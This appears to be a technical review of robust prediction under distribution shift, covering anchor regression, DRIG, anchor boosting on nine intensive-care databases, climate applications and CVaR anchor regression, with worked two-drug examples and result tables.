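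The result is consistent with the retinal-cell study by Shen and colleagues, in which DRIG did well. Their training data included an intervention on every covariate, which left few directions unseen.

Berarducci and colleagues provide some evidence on how often real shifts fall outside a robustness set. They trained on interventions on four of nine covariates in the same retinal cells. By their approximate classification, 121 of the 417 test environments fell within the set that pooled least squares already covers, 77 more fell within the larger set of their own method, and the remaining 219 fell outside both. Some of these 219 may have shifted too far in a familiar direction, or in the outcome, so the count doesn't only reflect unseen directions. It still suggests that a guarantee over the robustness set will often not apply.

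### What the older methods can answer

The new analysis measures how much prediction suffers when anchor regression and DRIG are relied on for shifts outside the span of the training shifts. It doesn't refute the methods' guarantees, which cover only shifts within that span.

The analyst must also supply the new estimator with $C$, the unseen directions and $\gamma'$, which the older methods do not need and the training data cannot confirm. If the new hospital does not shift the second dose, abstaining gives an error of 2.83, compared with 1.83 for DRIG. Unlabelled data from the new hospital would help a good deal, since the patients' doses show how the covariates have shifted.

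The bound on $\|b^*\|$ strongly affects the result because it treats positive and negative effects as equally plausible. Suppose doctors know the second drug never shortens the stay, so that $c$ lies between 0 and 1. The best coefficient for $\gamma'\ge1$ is then 0.5, not 0, and at $\gamma'=4$ its worst-case error is 3.08, compared with 6.83 for abstaining. The bound also depends on the units in which the hospital records each dose. An analyst who knows something about individual effects should use that knowledge directly instead of a bound on $\|b^*\|$.

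In finite sam, the analyst can't be certain which directions shifted in the training data. The estimator finds $\mathcal S$ from differences between the environments' second moments, and sampling noise makes those moments differ slightly in every direction. If hospital 1's second doses vary 2% more than hospital 0's by chance, the second drug appears to have shifted, and the estimate of $c$ is a ratio of two small errors. Kostin and colleagues prove that their estimator is consistent if the analyst can estimate $\mathcal S$ and $b^{\mathcal S}$ consistently, for example because the number of shifted directions is known.

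The same estimate also depends on the assumption that rules out shifts in $Y$ and $H$. If severity $\eta_1$, rather than dosing, were more variable in hospital 1, the difference between the hospitals would give a coefficient of 2 for the first drug, and the method would use this as the known causal effect, although the true effect is 1. Kostin and colleagues' account of which parts of $b^*$ can be identified from the data requires this coefficient to be causal, but DRIG's guarantee does not.

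### Causal diagrams in place of a numerical bound

Jalaldoust, Bellot and Bareinboim (2025) developed a related framework at the same time in *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization*. They also look for the largest error compatible with the training data, but their assumptions come from a causal diagram, which shows which variables influence which and marks those whose mechanisms may differ between the training environments and the new one. The framework does not assume linear equations, though its exact version requires variables with finitely many values. For larger problems, they represent the unknown mechanisms with neural networks, share parameters between environments wherever a mechanism is the same in the diagram, and search for the worst case with gradient methods. Another algorithm uses these worst cases to look for the best predictor.

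One of their examples shows how useful such knowledge is. Ten binary causes determine a binary outcome, apart from some noise. A variable $W$ usually reveals that noise, and a variable $Z$ is usually a copy of the outcome. In the new environment, the mechanism for $W$ changes but the one for $Z$ does not.

| Classifier uses | Error in training environment 1 | Error in training environment 2 | Error in the new environment |
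|---|---|---|---|
| The causes and $W$ | 1% | 4% | 49% |
| The causes | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| $Z$ | 3% | 5% | 4% |

$Z$ is an effect of the outcome, so a method that searches for causes would discard it. An analyst who knows that its mechanism is stable can keep it and do far better than the causal predictor. The linear framework makes the same allowance for covariates that will not shift. Kostin and colleagues describe their own approach as more agnostic because it needs several environments and no diagram. It does assume less about causal structure, but it requires numerical limits on the shifts and on $b^*$ instead. Whether a diagram or these limits are easier to defend depends on the application. Biologists may know which genes regulate one another, while a hospital may know only roughly how far its dosing could change.

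New data can replace either kind of assumption. Kostin and colleagues suggest computing the causal model under which the current predictor does worst and using it to choose the next experiment. In the two-drug example, that means finding a hospital that varies the second dose, which would reveal $c$. At $\gamma'=4$, the best achievable worst-case error would then fall from 6.83 to 1.83 if $c=1$, 2.63 if $c=0$, or 5.03 if $c=-1$.

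## Anchor methods tested on nine intensive-care databases

Nobody chose the differences between hospitals the way biologists chose the interventions in the gene experiments, which makes hospitals a harder test for methods that extrapolate from observed differences. *Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression*, by Malte Londschien, Manuel Burger, Gunnar Rätsch and Peter Bühlmann, reports the largest such test. It covers about 400,000 patients and 10 million observations from nine databases on three continents.

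The study has four prediction tasks. Two are regressions, which predict the logarithm of blood lactate 4 hours ahead and the logarithm of creatinine, a marker of kidney function, 24 hours ahead. The other two are classifications, which predict whether a patient will go into circulatory failure within 8 hours and whether severe acute kidney injury will begin within 48 hours. Each model uses 100 to 200 covariates that summarise the patient's recent history.

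| Database | Source | Patients | Circulatory failure | Mean log creatinine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUMCdb | Amsterdam | 19,993 | 9.3% | 0.22 |
| eICU | 207 US hospitals | 188,257 | 17.8% | 0.23 |
| HiRID | Switzerland | 33,586 | 5.2% | 0.12 |
| MIMIC-III (part) | Boston, 2001–2008 | 27,337 | 13.4% | 0.23 |
| MIMIC-IV | Boston, 2008–2022 | 65,204 | 13.2% | 0.27 |
| SICdb | Salzburg | 21,403 | 3.9% | 0.12 |
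| NWICU | 12 hospitals around Chicago | 22,969 | 15.1% | 0.25 |
| PICdb | Children's hospital in China | 12,565 | 1.2% | −0.38 |
| Zigong | Chinese patients with suspected infection | 2,583 | 4.6% | 0.05 |

The researchers expected the last three databases to differ most from the others. In the main comparisons, they trained models on the other six and used these three only for testing. To test on one of the six, they trained on the remaining five. Some of the difference comes from the labels, because PICdb and Zigong record blood pressure so rarely that the researchers had to change the rule for counting a patient as free of circulatory failure.

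### Anchor boosting step by step

Boosting builds a prediction by adding up many small decision trees, each of which corrects the errors of the ones before. Anchor boosting does this for the anchor objective. Let $f$ be the vector of current predictions and $r=\mathbf Y-f$ the residuals. The anchor loss is

$$\ell(f)=\tfrac12\|r\|^2+\tfrac12(\gamma-1)\|\Pi_{\mathbf A}r\|^2 .$$

Its gradient and its Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives), both with respect to the predictions this time and not to coefficients, are

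$$\nabla\ell=-\big(r+(\gamma-1)\Pi_{\mathbf A}r\big),\qquad \mathbf Q=\mathrm{Id}+(\gamma-1)\Pi_{\mathbf A}.$$

The algorithm then runs as follows.

1. Start by predicting the overall average for everyone.
2. Compute the negative gradient. With database labels as anchors, each entry is the observation's own residual plus $\gamma-1$ times the average residual in its database.
3. Fit a small tree to these values, using the covariates. The tree sorts the observations into leaves.
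4. Give each leaf the value that, together with the other leaves' values, minimises the anchor loss.
5. Add a tenth of the tree's output to the predictions and return to step 2, until there are 1,000 trees.

For step 4, let $\mathbf D$ be a matrix with one column per leaf, containing a 1 for each observation in that leaf and 0 elsewhere. The best leaf values are

$$(\mathbf D^\top\mathbf Q\,\mathbf D)^{-1}\mathbf D^\top\mathbf Q\,r .$$

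At $\gamma=1$, each leaf's value is the average residual in that leaf, as in ordinary boosting. At larger $\gamma$, the algorithm has to solve for all the leaf values together, because two leaves that contain patients from the same database both affect that database's average error.

A small example shows why this step is important. Two databases have four patients each, and the current predictions are one unit too low for everyone in the first and one unit too high for everyone in the second. A tree puts three patients from the first database and one from the second in its left leaf, and the other four in its right leaf. With $\gamma=5$, and before any shrinkage by the factor of a tenth:

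| Rule for the leaf values | Left leaf | Right leaf | Anchor loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tree | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Average residual | 0.5 | −0.5 | 12 |
| Average negative gradient | 2.5 | −2.5 | 20 |
| Second-order update | 1.25 | −1.25 | 7.5 |

A gradient step goes in the right direction but overshoots so far that the loss ends up where it started, and the overshoot gets worse as $\gamma$ grows. The first implementation used gradients alone and diverged whenever $\gamma$ was 50 or more, even when it added only a thousandth of each tree. With the second-order update, training on a million observations takes under a minute on a 32-core machine.

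For the classification tasks, they replaced the squared error with the negative log-likelihood and the residuals with the score residuals of Kook and colleagues. They used a probit link instead of a logistic one because the penalised logistic loss is not convex.

Anchor regression's guarantee for linear models does not extend to trees or other nonlinear models, so only empirical results can justify anchor boosting. A sum of trees is a step function, so if the largest dose in training was 4, the model predicts the same outcome at 6 as at 4, whatever the true relation is.

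### Gains by task and database

The baseline is the same model with $\gamma=1$, which is ordinary regression or boosting. For log creatinine, anchor boosting lowered the mean squared error by about 3% on PICdb and about 1% on eICU, HiRID, MIMIC-III and NWICU. The researchers report no notable gain on the other four databases. Linear anchor regression lowered the error by 1% to 3% on SICdb, Zigong and PICdb, and by less on eICU and MIMIC-III.

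The metric for acute kidney injury was the area under the precision-recall curve, which suits rare events. Anchor boosting improved it by about 4% on PICdb and about 1% on some other databases. For lactate and circulatory failure, the anchor penalty helped on some databases, often the three most dissimilar ones.

The two lists for creatinine overlap only partly. HiRID and NWICU gained notably only with trees, and SICdb and Zigong only with the linear model. A hospital could not easily have predicted whether the penalty would help it. Zigong's test set for this task is small, with about 270 patients.

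The researchers make a good case that even a 1% gain matters. They trained models on 25, 35, 50 and more patients from the target database until the local model matched the external one. Learning curves are flat at this stage, so matching a slightly lower error can take many more patients. For creatinine, anchor boosting on MIMIC-III and linear anchor regression on eICU, SICdb and Zigong roughly doubled the number of local patients needed for a match. The penalty produced its largest percentage gain on PICdb, whose patients are children. Even there, fewer than 100 local patients were enough to match any of the anchor models, so a model trained on adults was still a poor substitute for a little local data.

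This rescaling also accounts for differences in noise between databases. The variance of log lactate is about 2.5 times as large in eICU as in SICdb, so a large error may reflect a hard task rather than a large shift. When measured in numbers of local patients, the gains were largest for databases where the external model was worth the fewest patients, as expected from a method that protects against large shifts.

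### The choice of γ and of the anchors

All of these gains are for a favourable $\gamma$, which the researchers could identify only because they had outcomes from the target database. Cross-validation chose values that were too small for the three dissimilar databases, so a hospital without outcomes of its own is likely to gain less, especially where the possible gain is largest.

Boosting did not clearly show the trade-off between $\gamma$ and ordinary penalties that complicated the choice in linear models. Varying the number of trees from 500 to 2,000 hardly changed the shape of the curves, which suggests the anchor penalty acts mostly in the early trees.

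The main experiments used the database label as the anchor. For lactate, the researchers also tried three other anchors: the database label combined with admission type, insurance, ward and year; the diagnosis codes; and the identity of each patient. With each of them, some $\gamma$ above 1 lowered the error of the linear model on SICdb, NWICU and PICdb. Boosting behaved similarly but less smoothly.

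The diagnosis codes worked even though they are not valid anchors, plausibly because hospitals differ in their mix of diagnoses. Protecting against differences between diagnoses therefore also protects against part of the difference between hospitals. This explanation would not apply everywhere. For example, a code that only recorded the outcome, like the discharge code in the earlier example, would not give this protection.

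Patient identity is also a problematic anchor because the six training databases have about eight lactate observations per patient. The small-sample bias that Londschien described therefore limits the effective penalty strength to roughly eight, however large $\gamma$ is.

### When local data replace external data

A new hospital soon collects outcomes of its own, so the researchers also studied how to combine them with the external model. In the linear case, they fit the local data while pulling the coefficients towards the external ones, $\hat b_{\text{ext}}$:

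$$\min_b\ \sum_{i\in\text{local}}(Y_i-X_i^\top b)^2+\alpha\,\|b-\hat b_{\text{ext}}\|^2 .$$

A large $\alpha$ keeps the external model almost unchanged. For boosted trees, the method keeps the splits and replaces each leaf value with a weighted average of the old value and one computed from local patients. Updating the leaf values needs far less data than learning new splits. Cross-validation on the local patients sets the weights and $\gamma$ together, so the hospital no longer has to guess the size of the shift.

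The best policy for a hospital changes twice as its number of local patients grows. With very few, it is best to use the external model as it is, because there is too little information even to tune a refit. With more, refitting the external model is best. With a large number, it is best to train on local data alone, because the external data no longer help. The study shows the first change only in plots. The second occurs at about 10,000 to 50,000 local patients for the boosted models on AUMCdb, eICU, HiRID and the two MIMIC databases. On those databases, a purely local model needed about 1,500 to 15,000 patients to match the unmodified external one. For lactate and creatinine on PICdb, it needed only about 100.

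AUMCdb covers about 20,000 patients over 14 years. At that rate, a hospital would need 1 to 10 years of records to match the external model and 7 to 35 years before it could ignore external data. Most single hospitals would therefore spend a long time in the refitting stage. The upper figures are rough because several of the databases have far fewer than 50,000 patients, and the researchers used splines to extend the curves beyond the available data.

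The figure of several thousand patients is not specific to anchor methods. An overlapping group of researchers found a similar figure with a large foundation model for intensive care, which relies on scale instead of a causal penalty. They also estimated that quadrupling the external data helps about as much as doubling the local data.

### Earlier hospital comparisons

Even modest gains are unusual in this field. In *From Single-Hospital to Multi-Centre Applications* (2023), Rockenschaub, Hilbert and colleagues trained neural networks on three of four databases (AUMCdb, HiRID, eICU and MIMIC-IV) and tested them on the fourth. They compared ordinary training with five methods designed for new environments. The table gives the AUC for each task, averaged over the four test databases.

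| Method | Death | Acute kidney injury | Sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| Group DRO | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| V-REx | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| Fishr | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.59 |

The other two methods, one that aligns covariances and one based on meta-learning, did slightly worse than ordinary training on average. Group DRO was significantly better than ordinary training in two of twelve comparisons and never significantly worse. V-REx produced the largest single improvement, raising the AUC for kidney injury on HiRID from 0.683 to 0.754, but it lowered the AUC for kidney injury on eICU from 0.804 to 0.656. Pooling the data mattered more than the training method. A model trained on several databases did about as well as the best model trained on one, and the hospital doesn't have to know in advance which single database would work best.

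Rockenschaub and colleagues also describe two earlier studies that looked for shifts within eICU, one between regions of the United States. Ordinary models transferred well in those studies, so methods designed for distribution shift had little to improve. DRIG's small test on hospital data also used US regions as training environments.

The methods did no better on shifts over time. Guo, Pfohl and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness*, trained networks on Boston patients from 2008 to 2016 and tested them on patients from 2017 to 2019. IRM, group DRO and three methods that match distributions differed from ordinary training by at most 0.05 in AUC, in either direction. Tuning tended to choose penalties too weak to have much effect, and stronger ones did not help. Training on data from 2017 to 2019 gave an AUC up to 0.071 higher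 than ordinary training on the older data.

The nine-database study compares anchor models with their own $\gamma=1$ versions, not with group DRO or V-REx, and the measures differ, so it does not establish that anchor methods succeed where the others fail. AUC depends only on how a model ranks patients, so it does not change if every prediction at a new hospital is too high by the same amount. Mean squared error does change, and the anchor penalty acts on average errors of this kind. Some of the gain on lactate and creatinine may therefore come from a better average level. The improvement for kidney injury on PICdb cannot come from this, because the precision-recall curve also depends only on ranking.

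### Climate applications

Anchor regression has had clearer successes in climate science, where researchers often know which outside influence will change and can measure it. Székely, Sippel and colleagues (2022), in *Robust detection and attribution of climate change under interventions*, predicted the warming influence of carbon dioxide, in watts per square metre, from simulated temperature maps. The anchor was the strength of the sun, which varied by up to 6 watts per square metre in training and by 25 in the test.

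| Penalty strength | Error, sun unchanged | Error, strong solar changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 1.32 |
| 100 | 0.42 | 0.62 |

These are root mean squared errors. After squaring, the strong solar changes add 1.63 to the error at $\gamma=1$ and 0.21 at $\gamma=100$, but the error without solar changes is moderately higher at $\gamma=100$. The setting is close to ideal, though, because the researchers made the training data by scaling down the average pattern of the solar changes, so the test shift was a stronger version of the one in the training data.

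In *Robust detection of forced warming*, Sippel, Meinshausen and colleagues (2021) asked how much of the warming between 1980 and 2019 could be due to natural fluctuations. Climate models differ by up to a factor of ten in the size of these fluctuations over 40 years. The researchers trained on the models with small fluctuations and tested on those with large ones, using a measure of the fluctuations as the anchor. The prediction error was 35% to 43% higher on the test models than on the training models, compared with 72% to 79% higher for traditional methods.

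Anchor regression gives a higher minimum for the share of the 40-year warming trend caused by external influences. Judged against a climate model with typical fluctuations, the minimum is 85% with anchor regression and 76% with global mean temperature, each with more than 95% probability. Against the models with the largest fluctuations, it is still about 56% with anchor regression but as low as 10% with the traditional measures. Sippel and colleagues note that the method protects only against the chosen anchor. It offers no particular protection if all climate models get the pattern of natural fluctuations wrong.

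Both studies have a numerical anchor that directly measures what is expected to change. A hospital label, by contrast, stands for differences in patients, treatment, equipment and record-keeping all at once, and a new hospital may combine them differently. This probably explains much of why the gains in intensive care are smaller.

### Light sensors and arterial pressure

Saengkyongam, Gamella and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-causal domain generalization*, study problems in which the outcome causes the covariates, as when the state of the heart determines what a sensor records. They assume that environments disturb only the covariates. The average outcome is then the same everywhere, so an environment's average error can differ from another's only through $b^\top\mathbb E[X^e]$. The anchor penalty therefore needs no outcomes, and an analyst can compute it from unlabelled data. Their first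 method, MIR, does this. With $\mathbf V$ for the covariance matrix of the environments' mean covariates, it minimises

$$\mathbb E_{\text{train}}\big[(Y-X^\top b)^2\big]+\gamma\,b^\top\mathbf V\,b .$$

One test of MIR used a laboratory device in which six light sensors respond to a coloured lamp. The task was to infer the brightness of one colour while the experimenters shifted the average brightness of another. MIR's errors were lower than or similar to those of anchor regression, group DRO and pooled ridge regression in every setting. Its advantage was largest when only three of the five training environments had labels, as one would expect, since the other methods could not use the two unlabelled environments.

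The second test was to predict changes in stroke volume, the amount of blood the heart pumps per beat, from the arterial pressure of 128 surgical patients. Each patient was an environment. Baseline physiology differs so much between people that Saengkyongam and colleagues subtracted each patient's averages from the covariates and the outcome, which in effect does what anchor regression does at $\gamma=0$. After this centring, no differences in means remain between patients, so the anchor penalty is zero for every $b$, and they left anchor regression out of the comparison.

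They used VIR instead, which penalises reliance on covariates whose variances and covariances differ between patients. Like DRIG, it can learn from environments that have equal means, but it finds the directions of shift without using outcomes. VIR had lower errors than ridge regression and group DRO, and the gap was widest for the patients who were hardest to predict. Its predictions followed each patient's changes about as well as those of ridge regression, with a median rank correlation of about 0.8 for both, so its lower errors did not come merely from shrinking every prediction towards zero. The penalty was again hard to choose, and a version tuned on the test patient did considerably better than one tuned on the training patients.

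## Rare large shifts and the tail-average penalty

Anchor regression measures the training shifts by their mean square, so a large shift that occurs in only a few environments has little influence on the robustness set. An analyst can raise $\gamma$ until the set includes that shift, but this also enlarges the set in every other direction and worsens predictions in ordinary environments. Londschien raised this problem in 2026 and proposed CVaR anchor regression, which bases the penalty on the environments with the largest mean errors.

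One of Londschien's examples has two covariates, which we can read as the doses of two drugs:

$$X=\delta_e+H+\varepsilon_X,\qquad Y=H_1+H_2+\varepsilon_Y .$$

$H_1$ and $H_2$ are unrecorded aspects of severity. Each raises one of the doses and lengthens the patient's stay, but the drugs have no effect on $Y$. The entries of $H$ and $\varepsilon_X$ have variance 1. The shift $\delta_e$ is $(1,0)$ or $(-1,0)$ at 90% of the hospitals and $(0,3)$ or $(0,-3)$ at the other 10%, with both signs equally common.

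The mean square of the shift is $0.9\times1^2=0.9$ for the first dose and $0.1\times3^2=0.9$ for the second. Anchor regression therefore treats the two doses alike, and its robustness set is a disc of radius $\sqrt{0.9\gamma}$. The disc includes the rare shift $(0,3)$ only if $\gamma\ge10$. It then also includes shifts of 3 in the first dose, which never shifted by more than 1 in training. In general, a shift that occurs in a fraction $p$ of the data, in a direction that no other environment shares, is included only if $\gamma\ge1/p$. For one unusual hospital in a hundred, this requires $\gamma\ge100$.

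### Large errors that come from noise

Another approach, which may look simpler, is to give the worst environments more weight. *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization* (Eastwood, Robey and colleagues, 2022) describes a method that minimises the average error over the worst $\alpha$-fraction of environments. This tail average is called the conditional value at risk (CVaR). At $\alpha=1$ it is the ordinary average, and for small $\alpha$ the method becomes group DRO. *Distributionally Robust Language Modeling* (2019) applied the same tail average to the topics in a text corpus rather than to individual sentences, because the worst sentences could all be invalid.

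Noisy hospitals cause a milder version of that problem. The error in an environment has two parts,

$$R_e(b)=\mu_e(b)^2+\sigma_e^2(b),$$

where $\mu_e(b)$ is the mean of the residuals $Y-X^\top b$ and $\sigma_e^2(b)$ is their variance. In Londschien's model, the first part comes from the environment's shift and the second from its noise. Group DRO looks only at the sum, so a hospital with no shift at all can dominate the result if its outcomes are hard to predict.

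In the two-drug example, $\varepsilon_Y$ has variance 2 at the common hospitals and 1 at the rare ones. Write $V(b)=(1-b_1)^2+b_1^2+(1-b_2)^2+b_2^2$ for the rest of the residual variance. The errors are then

$$V(b)+2+b_1^2\ \text{ (common)},\qquad V(b)+1+9b_2^2\ \text{ (rare)}.$$

Minimising the larger of the two is the same as weighted least squares with a weight of 91% on the common hospitals. Those hospitals make up 90% of the data, so group DRO gives almost the same coefficients as pooled least squares. If the noise were equal everywhere, their weight would be only 42%, and the model would rely much less on the second dose. A modest difference in noise removes nearly all of the protection against the rare shift.

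*Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift* (Agarwal and Zhang, 2022) gives an even simpler case. One source of data always produces 0.1, and another produces 0 or 1 with equal probability. A single number, either 0.3 or 0.6, has to predict both. Predicting 0.3 gives a mean squared error of 0.04 on the first source and 0.29 on the second, while predicting 0.6 gives 0.25 and 0.26. The worst-case rule chooses 0.6, although 0.3 is far better on the first source and barely worse on the second. In the simulations in *Minimax Regret Learning for Data with Heterogeneous Subgroups* (2024), the group DRO solution likewise moved towards the noisiest groups as the noise levels diverged.

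Both papers propose minimising the largest regret across environments instead. Regret is a model's error in an environment minus the smallest error that any model of the same class could achieve there. Freni, Fries and colleagues (2025) show in *Maximum Risk Minimization with Random Forests* that changing the noise levels does not change the solution if each environment's noise has mean zero and constant variance given the covariates, and the class contains each environment's true regression function.

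Regret has its own drawbacks. In another example by Agarwal and Zhang, one model has errors of 0.5 and 0.9 on two distributions, and a second has errors of just over 0.5 and 0.4. The smallest achievable errors are 0 and 0.4, so the worst-regret rule chooses the first model by a tiny margin, although the other model has less than half its error on the second distribution. Londschien adds that subtracting a fixed amount per environment cannot remove noise whose effect depends on the coefficients. In the sedative example, severity contributes $(3-b)^2\operatorname{Var}(H)$ to the residual variance, so the extra error at a hospital with more varied patients depends on $b$.

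### A tail average of the mean errors only

CVaR anchor regression applies the tail average to the squared mean residuals and leaves the variances in an ordinary average. With $\omega^e$ for the weight of environment $e$, it minimises

$$\sum_e\omega^e\sigma_e^2(b)+\gamma\,\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha\big(\mu_e(b)^2\big),$$

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(z_e)=\max\Big\{\sum_eq_ez_e:\ \sum_eq_e=1,\ 0\le q_e\le\frac{\omega^e}{\alpha}\Big\}.$$

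Each new weight $q_e$ can be at most $1/\alpha$ times its training weight. With ten equally weighted hospitals, the penalty uses the average of the two largest squared mean residuals when $\alpha=0.2$, and only the largest when $\alpha=0.1$. When $\alpha=1$, the weights cannot change, and the method is ordinary anchor regression.

In the two-drug example with $\gamma=1$ and $\alpha=0.1$, the objective is $V(b)+1.9+\max(b_1^2,\,9b_2^2)$, where 1.9 is the average variance of $\varepsilon_Y$. At the minimum, the two terms inside the maximum are equal, so $b_1=3b_2$. The objective then becomes $29b_2^2-8b_2$ plus a constant, which is minimized at $b_2=4/29$, so $b_1=12/29$.

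| Method | First dose | Second dose | Error, common hospitals | Error, rare hospitals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled least squares | 0.34 | 0.34 | 3.22 | 3.17 |
| Group DRO | 0.34 | 0.35 | 3.21 | 3.21 |
| Anchor regression, $\gamma=10$ | 0.09 | 0.09 | 3.68 | 2.74 |
| CVaR anchor regression, $\gamma=1$, $\alpha=0.1$ | 0.41 | 0.14 | 3.45 | 2.45 |

The new method has lower errors than anchor regression at $\gamma=10$ in both kinds of hospital, because it keeps using the first dose as a sign of severity. Tuning $\gamma$ would not remove the difference, since no value brings anchor regression's error at the rare hospitals below 2.69. Group DRO has the smallest maximum error over the two kinds of hospital, because it minimizes that maximum. But $\varepsilon_Y$ accounts for 2 of the 3.21 error at the common hospitals, and no choice of coefficients can reduce that part.

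When the noise does not vary between environments, CVaR anchor regression at $\gamma=1$ has the same solutions as minimizing the tail average of the whole error. Its advantage over that simpler method comes from settings where the noise does vary and from the freedom to choose $\gamma$.

### The guarantee and the shape of the set

Londschien proves an exact guarantee in the linear structural model of anchor regression, requiring only that the noise be uncorrelated with the anchors. Let $\delta_e=\mathbf MA$ now be the full shift of $X$, $Y$ and $H$ in environment $e$. For every $b$, the objective equals the worst-case error over the set

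$$C^{\gamma,\alpha}=\bigcup_q\Big\{v:\ vv^\top\preceq\gamma\sum_eq_e\,\delta_e\delta_e^\top\Big\},$$

where the union runs over all the weights that the tail average allows.

The proof applies the anchor regression argument to each $q$. The error is a linear combination $w^\top(\varepsilon+v)$ of noise and shift. For fixed $q$, the maximum of $(w^\top v)^2$ is $\gamma\sum_e q_e\mu_e(b)^2$, where $\mu_e(b)=w^\top\delta_e$ is the mean residual. Maximizing over the allowed $q$ gives $\gamma$ times the tail average. The noise term $\mathbb E[(w^\top\varepsilon)^2]$ keeps its training weights, so a hospital gets no extra weight for being noisy. The theorem also holds for continuous anchors, although most of Londschien's examples use environment labels.

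Each $q$ defines one ellipsoid, and anchor regression uses only the ellipsoid with the training weights. Lowering $\alpha$ adds ellipsoids that stretch towards the less common shifts. The union of these ellipsoids contains the anchor regression set with the same $\gamma$ and lies within the one with penalty strength $\gamma/\alpha$.

If $\alpha$ is no larger than the smallest environment weight, $q$ can put all of its weight on a single environment. The set then has a simple form:

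$$C^{\gamma,\alpha}=\sqrt\gamma\,\operatorname{conv}\{\pm\delta_e\},$$

the convex hull of the training shifts and their negatives, scaled by $\sqrt\gamma$. The hull contains these points and everything between them. To see why the set stops there, take any direction $u$. Every $v$ in the set satisfies $(u^\top v)^2\le\gamma\max_e(u^\top\delta_e)^2$, so in no direction does it reach further than the largest scaled training shift. For $\gamma\ge1$ the set contains every training shift, however rare.

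In the two-drug example, the hull is the diamond

$$|v_1|+\frac{|v_2|}{3}\le\sqrt\gamma .$$

This already holds at $\alpha=0.1$, because a shift and its negative define the same ellipsoid and only their combined share of 10% matters. At $\gamma=1$ the diamond reaches 1 in the first dose and 3 in the second, whereas the circle for anchor regression at $\gamma=10$ reaches 3 in both. The worst-case error over the diamond is 3.35. The common hospitals have a slightly larger error, 3.45, because the guarantee applies to noise of average variance and their noise has above-average variance.

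The diamond excludes some combinations of the shifts it was built from. For example, a new hospital with the shift $(1,3)$, which combines both changes in full, is outside it until $\gamma$ reaches 4. If unusual hospitals tend to be unusual in several ways at once, an analyst should use a $\gamma$ above 1.

### Computation and the intercept

The tail average contains a maximum over weights, but the analyst does not have to search over them. An equivalent formula uses a threshold $t$:

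$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(Z)=\min_t\Big\{t+\frac1\alpha\,\mathbb E\big[\max(Z-t,\,0)\big]\Big\}.$$

The objective is then convex in $b$ and $t$ together. It has a kink where $Z=t$, so Londschien suggests replacing the maximum with a smooth approximation and sharpening it during the optimisation. Other limits on the weights, such as f-divergence balls from distributionally robust optimisation, would also give a convex problem and a similar theorem.

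One can handle the intercept by centring the data first or by adding a constant to both the covariates and the anchors. These give the same answer in ordinary anchor regression, but can differ with a tail average. Suppose that there are no covariates, that the outcome is 0 in three quarters of the data and 1 in the remaining environment, and that $\alpha=1/4$. Centring gives a prediction of $1/4$, the overall mean, while adding a constant gives $1/2$, which minimises the larger of the two errors. Londschien's software adds the constant, and for $\gamma\ge1$ the result still minimises a worst-case error, over a set that allows for changes in the average shift.

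### When the tail average does not help

Using the tail average has no advantage over using the overall average if the shifts have an elliptical distribution, such as the normal. The average of the largest squared mean residuals is then the same multiple $c_\alpha$ of the overall average for every $b$, so CVaR anchor regression is ordinary anchor regression with penalty strength $\gamma c_\alpha$. For normal shifts and $\alpha=0.1$, $c_\alpha$ is about 4.4, so CVaR anchor regression with $\gamma=1$ gives about the same coefficients as ordinary anchor regression with $\gamma=4.4$.

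The tail-average penalty also gives less precise estimates than anchor regression at the equivalent $\gamma$. For a variant of the sedative example with one normally distributed anchor, Londschien derives a formula for the large-sample variance of the coefficient. By this formula, the variance is about 1% higher at $\alpha=0.1$ and 4% higher at $\alpha=0.01$. The loss of precision is probably greater when the tail consists of a handful of hospitals, since the penalty then depends on very few means.

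Small environments are a more serious problem, because the upward bias in their squared sample means can put them in the tail even when their true mean residuals are small. With 20 patients per hospital in the two-drug example, the bias at the solution is about 0.16 at the common hospitals and 0.11 at the rare ones, while the true squared mean residual is 0.17 at both. The bias is larger at the common hospitals because their residuals are noisier, so sampling error partly restores group DRO's tendency to give noisier environments more weight.

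Cross-validation is also difficult when only one training hospital shows the rare shift. Holding out that hospital removes the direction of the shift from the training data, but keeping it in leaves no held-out hospital for testing protection against the shift.

Like anchor regression and unlike DRIG, the method also ignores shifts that change only the variances. Eastwood and colleagues point out that comparing models on their whole error can favour one that uses an effect of $Y$, because its error may stay moderate where the causal model's error grows with the noise. A different model can therefore sometimes reduce a large residual variance.

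Fitting a linear model when $Y=0.1X^3+\varepsilon_Y$ shows how much this can matter. Londschien simulated 1,000 environments with average shifts between 0 and 4.

| Method | Error at shift 0 | Error at shift 2 | Error at shift 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled least squares | 5.84 | 2.50 | 17.65 |
| Anchor regression, $\gamma=16$ | 5.09 | 2.45 | 18.79 |
| CVaR anchor regression, $\gamma=1$, $\alpha=0.1$ | 5.11 | 3.02 | 16.63 |
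| Tail average of the whole error, $\alpha=0.1$ | 8.67 | 4.85 | 11.50 |

About four fifths of the least-squares error at a shift of 4 is residual variance, because the curve is much steeper there than the fitted line. A penalty on mean residuals does little to reduce this variance. Using the tail average of the whole error instead gives far lower error at the largest shift but considerably higher error elsewhere. An analyst who suspects that the model is wrong in this way, and cares most about the extremes, may prefer this simpler method.

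Even when the linear model is correct and the shifts are rare, the gains can be small. In Londschien's third example, the outcome causes two covariates, and the first covariate shifts by an average of 4 in 2.5% of the environments. Moving from anchor regression at $\gamma=2$ to $\gamma=0.25$ with $\alpha=0.1$ lowers the error from 0.15 to 0.13 without a shift and from 0.53 to 0.50 at a shift of 4.

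### New York taxi trips

Londschien tested the method on records of New York City yellow taxis, using the pickup zone as the anchor. The models use variables such as distance, duration, time of day and payment type to predict the logarithm of the total amount paid. The training data cover 6,033,360 trips from July 2019 in 261 zones. The test data come from April 2020, when the pandemic had changed where and when people took taxis.

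The study fitted linear models, boosted trees and neural networks. For boosted trees, Londschien suggests updating the environment weights $q_e$ at every iteration. For networks, the natural choice is to train the threshold $t$ along with the network. As with anchor boosting, neither version has a worst-case guarantee.

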